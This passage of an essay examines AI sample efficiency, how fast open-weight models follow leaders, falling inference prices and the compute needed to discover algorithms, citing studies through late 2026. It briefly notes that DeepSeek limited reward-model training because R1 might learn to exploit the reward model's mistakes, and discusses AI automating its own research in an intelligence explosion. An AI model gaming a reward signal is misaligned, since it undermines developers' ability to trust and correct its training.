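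Charpentier and colleagues also found that training on 100 million words is not enough for models to learn reliably from examples in a prompt. They cite earlier research in which this ability appeared only after 2.5 billion to 5 billion tokens, or 25 to 50 times the amount of language in a childhood.

### Two hours of Atari

Programs can learn games from much less play than AlphaStar used. EfficientZero V2, a 2024 program described in *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, learns each of 26 Atari games from the equivalent of two hours of play. Its median score is 1.29 times the human baseline, and it beats that baseline in 15 of the games. It does badly in games that require long exploration before any reward, such as *Private Eye*, where it scores 100 points and people score about 70,000.

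The program learns a model of the game and practises inside it, taking dozens of simulated steps for each real one. Dreamer 4 uses a similar method in Minecraft. It learned to find diamonds from 2,500 hours of recorded play, without interacting with the game itself, and outperformed systems that had used 100 times as much data.

Byrnes thinks imagined practice should count as experience when comparing machines with people, because a person who replays a memory has to stop paying attention to the world and so uses up some of a lifetime. But an engineer with little data and plenty of computers can ignore this objection. Replay and imagined practice let the engineer use more computation in place of more data, which turns a learning requirement into a hardware requirement. These methods work best where a program can learn an accurate model of its surroundings, which is much easier for an Atari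 game than for a company.

### Learning during use

Patel's comparison counts only what a model reads in training. A common reply is that the fair comparison is between a person's learning and the model's learning within a session, because training happens once and produces a system that can then learn new things quickly in use. Patel states this argument himself in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. A developer can spread the cost of training over billions of sessions, and a model can often use an unfamiliar programming tool after reading the manual once.

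Results on the ARC-AGI tests support this reply. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* takes results on the earlier tests as a sign that models with richer training need fewer examples to learn a new pattern. The newest test, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small games without instructions, so players must discover the rules and the aim by trial and error. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, people could solve every game and the best models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup.

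The best models can now work out many unfamiliar rules for themselves, at least in small games, although they still don't get a perfect score on the standard setup. They can do so only after training on trillions of tokens, and outsiders don't know how much of that training involved similar games. The games are also short, whereas people often need months to become useful in a new job.

Storing months of experience takes a lot of memory with present designs. Patel calculates that Meta's Llama 3 70B keeps about 320 kilobytes of working memory for every token it reads in a session, 35 million times as much as its parameters store per token of training text. At 2,000 words an hour, six months of work is about 2 million words, which would fill more than 600 gigabytes, the combined memory of nearly 30 gaming graphics cards. Newer designs can compress this memory, but it still isn't carried over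 to the next session.

Moving the lessons into the parameters brings back the old inefficiency. Patel's example is the software company Cursor's code-completion model, which is updated as people use it but learns a single objective from more than 400 million requests a day. A newer method, on-policy self-distillation, trains the model to make the same predictions without its notes from a long session as it would make with them. This method provides feedback on every token, though Patel does not claim it has solved the problem.

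### Why each new skill takes so many examples

A stronger argument for the gap concerns skills that a model learns after it has been trained on most of the internet. Patel says developers hire hundreds of experts to produce examples of a single kind of office work, and the model may then attempt each task hundreds or thousands of times. An educated person does not need 100 teachers to learn another programming language. Neither evolution nor childhood explains this difference, because the model has also had broad training by then.

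Part of the reason is the limit Turing noticed in teaching by reward and punishment. A pass or fail carries at most one bit of information, however long the attempt. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that models doing long reasoning tasks may gain less than one bit for every 10,000 tokens they write.

Millidge explains in *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) why reinforcement learning works on language models even though rewards carry little information. Predicting text gives a model much more information, but most of it is about exactly which word comes next, which matters little. All the information in a reward is about whether the model did the task. He adds that training a model to copy the attempts produced during reinforcement learning works less well than rewarding it directly,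 so the benefit must come from the objective and not the data. If he is right, the number of tokens or bits is a poor measure of what a learner needs.

### What a better algorithm would need

Byrnes expects the missing algorithm not to need the enormous collection of human writing that language models imitate. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he cites Nicaraguan Sign Language, which children created although nobody around them used a grammatical language they could learn. A language model trained from scratch on text without grammar would not start producing grammatical sentences. People also notice when they don't understand something and ask about it, while a model in training only learns to predict the words.

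Such a learner would still have to read to learn medicine or law, since nobody rediscovers them alone. It would need about as many books as a student does, and those are easy to supply. The sign language example shows that people can invent grammar without copying it, but the children who did so had one another to talk to, and the example is weaker evidence about other kinds of knowledge.

*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* draws the opposite conclusion about hardware. Nearly all the known ways to save data, such as imagined practice, rereading, synthetic text and larger models, require more compute. The essay therefore estimates that training a general intelligence takes at least 1,000 times the compute that the best gaming card can supply. Byrnes answers that his low estimate rests mainly on how much computation the brain does, and only partly on how little data it needs.

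Known methods generally need more compute to learn from less data, but the pattern-training experiment by Lee and colleagues is an exception that saved both. The brain would be a much larger exception if Carlsmith's central estimate of its computation is right. Present evidence shows how to reduce the learning requirement by using more hardware, but not how to make both requirements as small as Byrnes expects.

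AI systems may instead find the better algorithm. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) examines a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and each generation speeds up work on the next. It argues that these systems need to invent a learning algorithm as efficient as a person's, rather than gather data about every job in the economy, and that learning algorithms transfer well between subjects even though trained models do not. For example, AlphaZero used the same method to master both chess and Go, and the Transformer, designed for text, also works for images and sound.

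Forethought expects two data problems to slow an intelligence explosion. Developers now improve their data largely by drawing on human experts, and once AI exceeds those experts, it will have to produce better examples from scratch. Models also learned existing techniques from millions of explanations and programs, which won't yet exist for new techniques when they arrive. A few AI-written papers would not fill that gap for a model that needs many examples to learn. Forethought would be surprised if these problems more than doubled the length of the explosion, and it expects progress to keep accelerating because they slow every step about equally.

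Forethought is less confident about the stage before that. If skills learned by reinforcement don't generalise well, developers may have to build training data for most parts of a researcher's job, which could delay the automation of research considerably. The forecast also extrapolates past gains in efficiency, and Forethought accepts that many of those may have come from better data. Patel and Han's results make this problem more serious, because the supply of unfiltered web pages is limited and there is a limit to how well developers can filter them.

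In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) found it very implausible that an automated researcher without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem people have worked on for most of a century. That looks less implausible now that Alpöge and Claude have proved the Riemann hypothesis, an even older problem. However, nobody can check a new learning algorithm line by line, as Lean checked their proof.

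### Skills with slow feedback

Some experience takes time to produce, however fast the computers are. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel asks how a model could practise building a business, winning a court case or running an election campaign. A model can attempt a thousand identical copies of a programming task at once and get each result within minutes or hours, but a campaign produces one result after months or years, and nobody can rerun it with a single decision changed. He thinks this is also partly why models have been slow to learn to use ordinary websites. A company can't send a thousand agents to practise on Amazon's checkout page, so it has to build a copy first.

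Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that better learning algorithms won't be enough for most tasks, because the data to learn from does not exist. The internet is full of advice about negotiating or running a company, but it has few records of each step people took and what happened as a result. Software is unusual because the code itself is the work. Reed doubts that simulations can fill the gap, since they would have to predict what customers and voters want before those people choose. Even in programming, he notes, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that pass the automatic grading on one popular test.

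Reed is right that a better algorithm can't learn from records that nobody has made. But people become good at politics or business with very few results of their own to learn from, so a learner as efficient as a person would also need few. Patel makes the same argument about robotics. He calls it an algorithms problem because people learn to steer existing robots so quickly.

Forethought calculates that if 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their screens and wore cameras, AI would have over 300 years of experience in the job within four months. That would cover most daily tasks, but employers would have to agree to the recording. Many now refuse to let AI companies train on their data, because rivals could then buy the same skills. Forethought expects exclusive contracts and competition to overcome this reluctance, and guesses that AI could learn most work in competitive industries within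 a year of the explosion.

Four months of recordings cannot include both a decision and a result that appears five years later. A thousand copies of a system could each start a company and learn from all thousand outcomes, but they would have to wait for the first results, and then wait again to test what they had learned.

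## What happened after a working recipe became known

AI developers usually find out within months whether a rival's method works for them too, so the spread of methods since 2024 is a natural experiment. Once one developer has shown that something can be done, the others' releases indicate how soon they can match it and roughly what it costs them.

### From o1 to R1

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released the first versions of o1, a reasoning model that writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI said it had trained o1 by reinforcement learning, and published graphs in which accuracy rose with more of this training and with more time to think, but it kept the recipe secret. Second Thoughts' *China’s DeepSeek Adds a Weird New Data Point to The AI Race* explains that users saw only the final answer and a brief summary of the chain of thought. Other developers therefore knew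 the central idea and that it worked, but had to find the rest themselves.

DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025, 130 days after OpenAI released o1-preview, and published the model's parameters and a description of its training. The next day, the Interconnects article *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs* called R1 a true replication of o1. On Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many tests, the finished version of o1 from December 2024 scores 142.7 and DeepSeek's May 2025 update of R1 scores 142.2. By that measure, DeepSeek took about five months to roughly match the finished o1.

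DeepSeek started from V3, a language model it had released in December. It gave the model problems in mathematics and programming whose answers a computer could check, and rewarded correct ones. The usual method of reinforcement learning trains a second large network to predict how well each attempt will turn out. DeepSeek had published a cheaper method, group relative policy optimization, months before o1 appeared. The model attempts each problem several times, and the program compares every attempt with the group:

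advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

If 4 of 16 attempts are correct, each correct one gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58, and training makes the model more likely to write the correct ones. If all 16 are wrong, the model learns nothing from them.

Training V3 in this way produced R1-Zero, which learned to check its own work without being shown how. According to *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning*, it also tended to mix languages and write unreadable text. DeepSeek fixed this by alternating reinforcement learning with training on readable examples. *DeepSeek R1*, a technical summary, reports that in the last stage, too much randomness in the model's word choices made its text incoherent. DeepSeek also rewarded answers that scored well with a model of human preferences, but only in the final 400 of 1,700 steps,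 because R1 might otherwise have learned to exploit that model's mistakes. DeepSeek tried rewarding individual steps of the reasoning, and searching through possible solutions as AlphaGo searches through moves, but neither worked.

DeepSeek's recipe for r1 contained almost nothing about the practice problems or the programs that graded them, as a reader quoted in Mowshowitz's *On DeepSeek's r1* pointed out. Even so, within days Jiayi Pan and colleagues at Berkeley had reproduced the basic effect in an arithmetic game for less than $30 of computing. Their model with 3 billion parameters learned to try out solutions and check them, but the one with 0.5 billion only guessed an answer and stopped.

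### What R1 cost

DeepSeek-AI later published the computing costs of R1 in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). The table adds the company's earlier figure for V3. The H800 is a version of Nvidia's H100 chip made for the Chinese market.

| Stage | H800 processor-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3, the starting model | 2,788,000 | $5.6 million |
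| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Producing training examples | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |

DeepSeek's reasoning training took 147,000 processor-hours and cost $294,000, about 5% of the cost of V3. A well-funded university laboratory could afford that, but few could afford to train V3. The figures exclude salaries, failed experiments, the price of buying the chips, and trials with a smaller model on other processors.

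Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* estimates that training DeepSeek V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP over 55 days, with the chips running at 23% of their top speed. Some people doubted that so little compute was enough, since Llama 3 70B had used about twice as much and did worse on tests. Epoch AI attributes the difference to V3's better design. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much compute o1 took, so it is unclear whether R1 took less.

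### Learning from a rival's answers

A follower can also save compute by training on the leader's outputs. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025), media reports suggested that OpenAI researchers thought DeepSeek had done this. DeepSeek told the referees of its R1 paper that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, although V3 was trained on web pages that may have included AI-written text. DeepSeek could not have copied o1's chains of thought just by querying the model, because OpenAI hid them. It could have collected o1's final answers or the outputs of older models, and outsiders can't rule that out without seeing the training data.

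In DeepSeek's own experiments, a model with 32 billion parameters improved more by learning from a stronger model's examples than by being trained with the recipe itself. DeepSeek trained six smaller models, with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by R1. The version with 32 billion parameters solved 72.6% of the problems from a 2024 mathematics contest. When DeepSeek instead used reinforcement learning on the same starting model, without R1's examples, it solved 47%.

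In February 2026 Anthropic made a more specific accusation against followers. It said that DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. That is little text compared with the trillions of tokens used to train a model from scratch, but it is 20 times the number of examples that DeepSeek used for its six small models. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*, which gives an investor's view, argues that distillation shortens the expensive last stretch between a strong model and a leading one, but that Chinese companies also have excellent researchers and strong models of their own. If distillation does help in this way, a follower's compute bill understates what its model cost to produce, by an amount that nobody has measured.

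### Three months behind

R1 was an open-weight model, so anyone can download its parameters. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measures how far such models trail the best publicly available proprietary ones by taking an open model's score on an index of many tests and finding when a proprietary model first reached it. On 3 December 2026, the best open model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and its successor had since raised the record to 368. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. R1 was 130 days behind when it came out, so the lag has not changed much in two years.

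Three months is a low estimate. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in early 2026. Barry estimates that the best open model is six to seven months behind on cybersecurity (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and finds a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. The lag may be shorter on public tests because followers train for them or choose to focus on the skills they measure. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models.

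Epoch AI's records, which include estimates of training compute, suggest how much less of it followers need.

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 142.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, updated | May 2025 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 142.2 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148.2 |

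The updated R1 matched Claude 3.7 Sonnet three months after Sonnet's release, with about an eighth of the compute. Kimi K2.5 came close to GPT-5 less than six months after GPT-5's release, with about an eleventh of the compute, although Epoch AI calls its figure for GPT-5 speculative. DeepSeek's compute hardly changed between May and December 2025, while its score rose by more than four points. Better methods, data or teacher models must have produced most of that rise, unless the compute estimates leave out a lot of reinforcement learning.

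A tenth of the leader's compute is still a lot. Training Kimi K2.5 would have cost roughly $10 million at DeepSeek's prices, and the same computation would take more than 2,000 years on a 2022 gaming card. The training used about 100 times as much compute as Byrnes's estimate for a human upbringing. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) includes MiniMax and Zhipu among the "compute-poor" companies, but they are poor only by the standards of the largest AI companies. Together, the two spent less than a tenth as much on compute in 2025 as Anthropic did.

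Running the best open models also takes more hardware than most people who download them have. *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that Kimi K3, released in July 2026, takes up about 1.56 terabytes and needs at least eight of Nvidia's GB300 processors. On the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, the best open model that fitted on one data-centre processor scored 23 points below the leader. But Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the performance of the best models within about a year.

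### The falling price of a fixed score

Running costs fall quickly once a level of ability exists. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the cheapest way to reach given scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games. They found that the price fell about 13-fold a year. Their main example is GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology. In January 2025 it cost about 30 cents a question to score 75%, using a new OpenAI reasoning model. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for $0.0004 a question. (The 75% allows for lucky guesses. Tom's Hardware gives the raw score as 81.25%.)

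The price in that example fell 725-fold in 18 months, or about 80-fold a year, which is unusually steep. Prices fall fastest just after a level of ability is first reached, by about 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge extra for a new ability until competitors catch up. One reader objected that investors are covering the companies' losses, so this subsidy may explain part of the fall.

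A follower's model can also be much cheaper to use than the one it matches. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, and Zhipu released its open model GLM-5.2 that June. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests models on command-line tasks, GLM-5.2 scored within a point of Opus 4.7 and, according to Tom's Hardware, cost less than a fifth as much per test.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, tried to separate the causes. They collected prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and calculated how the cost of running a whole test changed for models with the same score. They used the whole test because reasoning models may cost less per token but write many more tokens. Anyone with the hardware can sell access to an open model, so its price should stay close to the cost of running it. Comparing the trend for all models with the trend for open ones therefore gives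 a rough measure of shrinking profit margins. They then divided the open-model trend by the fall in hardware prices and attributed the rest to algorithms. The yearly reductions for models that offered the best score for their price break down as follows.

| Cause | Science exam | Mathematics contest |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1.2× | 2.5× |
| Cheaper hardware | 1.4× | 1.4× |
| Algorithms (the remainder) | 3.2× | 3.3× |
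| Total | 5.3× | 11.7× |

The similar remainders for the two tests are encouraging, but the 90% confidence interval for the science figure runs from 1.5 to 6.8. The gain from algorithms on the science exam also disappears when all open models are included, even those that were worse value than earlier ones. The hardware adjustment may also be slightly too large. The researchers assume the price of a given amount of computing falls by 30% a year, but the title of the Epoch AI analysis they cite refers to a 30% rise in performance per dollar. Using that figure would increase the remainder to about 3.5.

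### Why cheaper running need not mean cheaper training

The remainder includes any change that reduces the compute needed to run a model, even if it increases the compute needed to train it. For example, a developer can train a small model on far more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends. Epoch AI found in 2025 that recent open models had used about 20 times the recommended amount of data per parameter. By the Chinchilla formula for loss, such a model can match one 3.2 times its size if it trains on 6.2 times as much text as the larger model. The smaller model then takes 3.2 times less compute to run but about 1.9 times (6.2/3.2) as much to train.

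Shrinking the model further takes much more text and training compute. A model a fifth of the best size needs about 26 times the text and 5 times the training compute, and by this formula a model more than about ten times smaller could not catch up with any amount of text. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a rougher estimate, which includes distillation, that cutting running costs tenfold takes 10 to 100 times as much additional training compute.

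Distillation also hides part of the cost of training. Byrnes argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that distillation explains most of the threefold yearly fall in running costs. Each new generation of large models is used to train a better generation of small ones, which reach performance levels that once required large models. If he is right, running costs have been falling partly because companies keep paying for bigger training runs. He has no experiment that separates distillation from other improvements, and Gundlach and colleagues count both as algorithmic progress.

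### Why companies keep buying more compute

Spending on the best models has risen sharply, even as the price of reaching a fixed score has plunged. According to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*, which cites Epoch AI, the cost of training leading language models has risen about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of that year, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. It also estimated that the world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year.

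Companies may be buying more compute because better software gets more useful work from each chip, which makes chips more valuable. Alternatively, the known recipe may still need more compute to reach abilities that no model has yet. If the first explanation were sufficient, a company with a fixed budget could keep up with the leaders and would buy more compute only because it was profitable. That company should progress more slowly if the recipe needs more compute.

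The evidence on running costs supports both explanations, depending on the test. Gundlach and colleagues compared the best models' progress with progress at a constant cost per test. On the science exam, holding the cost constant roughly halved the rate of improvement. The best models improved only 14% faster on mathematics and 12% faster on programming than models held to a constant cost. They suggest that reinforcement learning may have helped more on these two tests without directly making the models more expensive to run. Even so, the price of running the best available model rose 3-fold to 18-fold a year. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to set one of its early records on the ARC-AGI reasoning tests.

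DeepSeek's progress in 2025 shows that a company can improve its models considerably with little extra training compute. But DeepSeek was following others, and its December model scored below GPT-5, released four months earlier. Nobody has shown that a company could have set the new records on DeepSeek's budget.

The growth in the cost of leading training runs is better evidence on this question than total spending, which includes many chips that run existing models for customers. Epoch AI estimates that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, much faster than computing capacity in general. However, companies might be overspending on training runs to beat one another by a few months.

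Hardware has been easy to supply in one sense. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) argues that the chip industry was ready for the AI boom. Before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, factories were already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mainly for games, and could easily switch to AI chips. The essay estimates that the supply of AI computing has grown 1,000-fold since the start of 2022. This hardware overhang differs from the kind McCarthy had in mind, because the factories existed but most of the machines still had to be built. Only companies able to spend billions of dollars could use that capacity to train a leading model.

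The short lag of open models is also weak evidence of how hard it is to reach a new level. Interconnects argues that the best proprietary models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible, which leaves open models permanently catching up. Models with matching scores are also not always equally useful. According to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas Kimi K3 can do many of the programming tasks behind the rapid growth in Anthropic's revenue.

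Followers have needed bigger models to stay this close. Kimi K2.5 has about a trillion parameters. Moonshot released Kimi K3 six months later. It takes up 1.56 terabytes, which implies nearly three trillion parameters at slightly over half a byte each.

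## Whether finding the software itself takes large computers

Followers like Moonshot start from methods others have already tried. The original claim is about the people who find those methods. Under that claim, finding the software and supplying the hardware are separate jobs. But if researchers need large computers to find the software, they can't leave the hardware until later.

### The compute behind 36 innovations

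*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 innovations used in the main training stage of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, Barnett added up the FLOP spent on every model in the paper that introduced it and noted the combined speed of the hardware. The last column below converts some of his totals into money at the price per FLOP that DeepSeek paid to train V3.

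| Innovation | Year | FLOP | Cost at V3's price |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 2017 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | $33 |
| Transformer | 2017 | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ | $75 |
| FlashAttention | 2022 | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | $1,200 |
| Chinchilla rule | 2022 | 1.1 × 10²³ | $200,000 |
| Latent attention (compresses a model's working memory) | 2024 | 1.6 × 10²³ | $290,000 |
| Multi-token prediction (trains a model to predict several tokens ahead) | 2024 | 3.9 × 10²³ | $720,000 |

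The Transformer's inventors used one machine with eight Nvidia chips. Its peak speed was about 8.5 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, almost exactly the same as a single gaming card from 2022.

Barnett then asked how many of the innovations researchers could have developed under a limit on compute. They could still have developed about half with no more FLOP than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, or with no more hardware than eight H100s. The machine Karpathy rented for $24 an hour had eight H100s, so an ordinary laboratory could have developed that half.

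The older innovations account for most of this result. Excluding innovations that used almost no FLOP, the compute behind a new innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year, while the computing a dollar buys grew about 1.3-fold. All eight innovations from 2024 took more compute than training GPT-2, which took roughly 2 × 10²¹ FLOP. Barnett has no hardware figures for the 2024 innovations, so the result for eight H100s covers only earlier ones. If the trends continue, the median innovation of 2028 will take 10²⁴ FLOP, or about $2 million at V3's price, and some 1,000 H100s. That is still 10 to 100 times less than developers used for the largest models of 2025.

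Researchers may be using more compute just because they have more. Barnett found that papers from groups with faster hardware also used more FLOP, and he expects that researchers with less would run smaller experiments and stop failing ones sooner. His totals are a minimum for the compute researchers used, but they don't show how little would have been enough.

The actual amount of computing used was probably much higher, because published papers rarely report failed experiments or later tests on bigger models. The Chinchilla figure seems to leave out even the training of Chinchilla, which took about 6 × 10²³ FLOP. The Decoder reports METR's estimate that each 1% gain in the NanoGPT speedrun took about 16 hours of labour, and that contestants spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work. The computing for those failures cost little, since one run at the record speed costs less than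 60 cents. At $150 an hour, 16 hours of labour costs as much as about 4,000 such runs. Testing an idea with a full-size training run, however, costs millions of dollars.

Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no FLOP. Most of these do the same arithmetic more efficiently, so researchers can check that the answers are right without training a whole model. Some still needed very fast hardware. Researchers tested one method of dividing a training run between chips on the equivalent of about 480 H100s. But such a method only helps large clusters work better, so somebody whose program ran well on a single card, as Byrnes expects, would have no use for it.

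### Ideas that change with scale

Ilya Sutskever, one of the three researchers behind AlexNet and a co-founder of OpenAI, thinks that testing a new idea takes some compute but not the most available. He told Patel in November 2025 that AlexNet was built on two graphics processors, and that "No single transformer paper experiment used more than 64 GPUs of 2017". Barnett's figure of eight chips is consistent with this. Sutskever accepts that more compute helps a company build the best system, especially when everyone uses the same approach. He also described researchers in the 1990s who had good ideas but could run only tiny demonstrations, which convinced nobody.

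Patel replied that the Transformer did not become famous at once, and that people adopted it because it kept working as they gave it more compute. Sutskever agreed. Patel then asked how a laboratory with 50 ideas could tell which was the next Transformer without the computers its rivals had. Sutskever runs such a laboratory, Safe Superintelligence, which had raised $3 billion. Patel cited estimates that OpenAI was spending $5 to $6 billion a year on experiments alone. Sutskever answered that big companies divide their research compute among many projects and that his company had enough to prove its own approach, a claim in which he has a commercial interest.

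Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's very large model GPT-4.5, has had the opposite experience. Anson Ho quotes him in the Epoch AI newsletter as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* quotes a member of the same team as saying they had done "a number of very large de-risking runs", meaning trial runs to find problems before the main one. Even OpenAI could not test everything at that size. Epoch AI thinks that experimenting with the later stages of training on a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken too much time or compute, which helps explain why OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5.

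A small test can also make a good idea look bad. Suppose an old method's excess loss falls as compute grows with an exponent of 0.05, a new method's falls with an exponent of 0.06, and the two losses are equal at 10¹⁹ FLOP.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Excess loss, old method | Excess loss, new method |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁷ | 1.26 | 1.32 |
| 10¹⁹ | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10²⁵ | 0.50 | 0.44 |

A researcher who tests both methods at 10¹⁷ FLOP will find that the old one needs only 40% as much compute to match the new one, and will probably drop the new one. At 10²⁵ FLOP, the old method would need 16 times as much compute as the new one to perform equally well.

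The researcher could avoid this mistake by training models of several small sizes and comparing the slopes. Between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁷ FLOP, the old method's excess loss falls by 21% and the new one's by 24%. That difference is measurable, but a poor choice of settings, like the wrong dropout in Gundlach's small LSTM, could easily hide it.

The two scale-dependent advances that Gundlach and colleagues identified differ in how much compute was used to find them. The Transformer was far ahead of older designs at the scale of its first paper, so eight chips were enough to show its advantage. The Kaplan and Chinchilla rules perform about equally well at 10¹⁹ FLOP, so a single comparison at that size would not have shown which is better. DeepMind used thousands of times that much compute to find the Chinchilla rule.

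Some methods don't work on models below a certain size. Ho's examples are learning from human preferences and training models to reason, which he thinks would probably have been a waste of time with GPT-2. People could have had both ideas then, but they needed larger models to test them. In such cases it is hard to say that anyone "knew" the right software before the hardware was available.

### Whether thinking can replace experiments

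A laboratory with few chips can hire more researchers, who can plan each experiment more carefully and learn more from small ones. In economics, the elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. If labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute, a company that minimises its costs will use about σ% more compute per researcher.

A common formula combines compute K and labour L into a single quantity of research effort:

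F = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Suppose that K and L both start at 1, and that a laboratory then gets 100 times as much labour but no more compute.

| σ | Research effort afterwards |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1× |
| 0.5 | 2× |
| 1 | 10× |
| 2.58 | 35× |

When σ is below 1, economists call the inputs complements, and the fixed input limits how far research effort can rise. With σ at 0.5, unlimited labour could at most double research effort. When σ is 1 or more, enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute.

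For a long time researchers chose a value for σ without much evidence. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) takes σ to be 1 for scientists and compute, and examines what would change if scientists were harder to replace. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* treats compute for experiments as the only input to algorithmic progress, partly to simplify the mathematics. On that assumption, a laboratory that hired more people but bought no chips would not make algorithmic progress any faster.

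In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) made the first attempt to estimate σ from the behaviour of leading AI companies. They collected 27 yearly observations of wages, headcounts, chip rental prices and training compute for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They measured how compute per researcher changed as labour became more expensive relative to compute. They estimated σ at 2.58, which would make labour a very good substitute for compute.

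But a bigger model may also need bigger experiments. In a second version, Whitfill and Wu replaced raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, meaning tests close to the size of its largest training runs. They estimated σ at −0.10. The theory doesn't allow a negative value, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that labour can't replace such experiments at all.

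An invented example shows how the same facts can give both answers. Suppose that wages double, the price of a FLOP halves, and companies then have 36 times as much research compute per researcher. Labour has become four times as expensive relative to compute, so the increase fits a σ of 2.58, since 4^2.58 is about 36.

Now suppose the largest training runs have also grown 36-fold. An experiment of that size costs 18 times as much as before, or nine times as much relative to wages. Yet each researcher still runs as many experiments as before, even though companies could have saved money by hiring more people and running fewer experiments. The companies are behaving as if people can't replace experiments, which means σ is zero.

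Neither estimate is strong evidence. Whitfill and Wu had only one figure for research compute, a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company and year. They therefore assumed that the number of frontier-size experiments never changed, so the second estimate depends largely on changes in headcount. They acknowledge that it could be badly wrong. The headcounts also include sales and office staff. The first estimate falls to 1.49 when they use only data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 when they calculate compute prices differently. At 0.89, labour and compute would be complements, as they are in the second estimate.

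The compute needed to find the software depends largely on how small an experiment can be and still give the right answer. If researchers can judge a method from a test a thousandth the size of a full training run, they can run 1,000 times as many tests on the same chips. Sutskever's examples suggest that small tests are often enough, but Paino's experience suggests that they often mislead. When they do, more efficient algorithms don't directly help, because, as Whitfill and Wu point out, they reduce the compute needed for experiments and full training runs by the same factor. A company that uses the savings to train larger models can therefore run no more frontier-size experiments than before.

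### Larger training runs as a source of progress

Ho argues in the Epoch AI newsletter that economists' models of AI research leave out the growth in compute used for training runs. In the models he knows of, software progress depends on research effort alone, or on effort combined with compute for experiments. But if most of the measured progress came from using ever more compute with a few methods that work better at larger scale, much of what looks like the result of research came from buying chips. The models would then overestimate how much progress extra researchers could make on the same hardware.

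Ho also gives several possible answers to his own argument. Researchers might find many improvements that each help a lot at every scale, or a method with such a steep scaling law that it helps enormously at present budgets. He thinks both are probably hard to find, since otherwise people would have found them already, but he accepts that many very capable AI researchers might succeed where people have failed.

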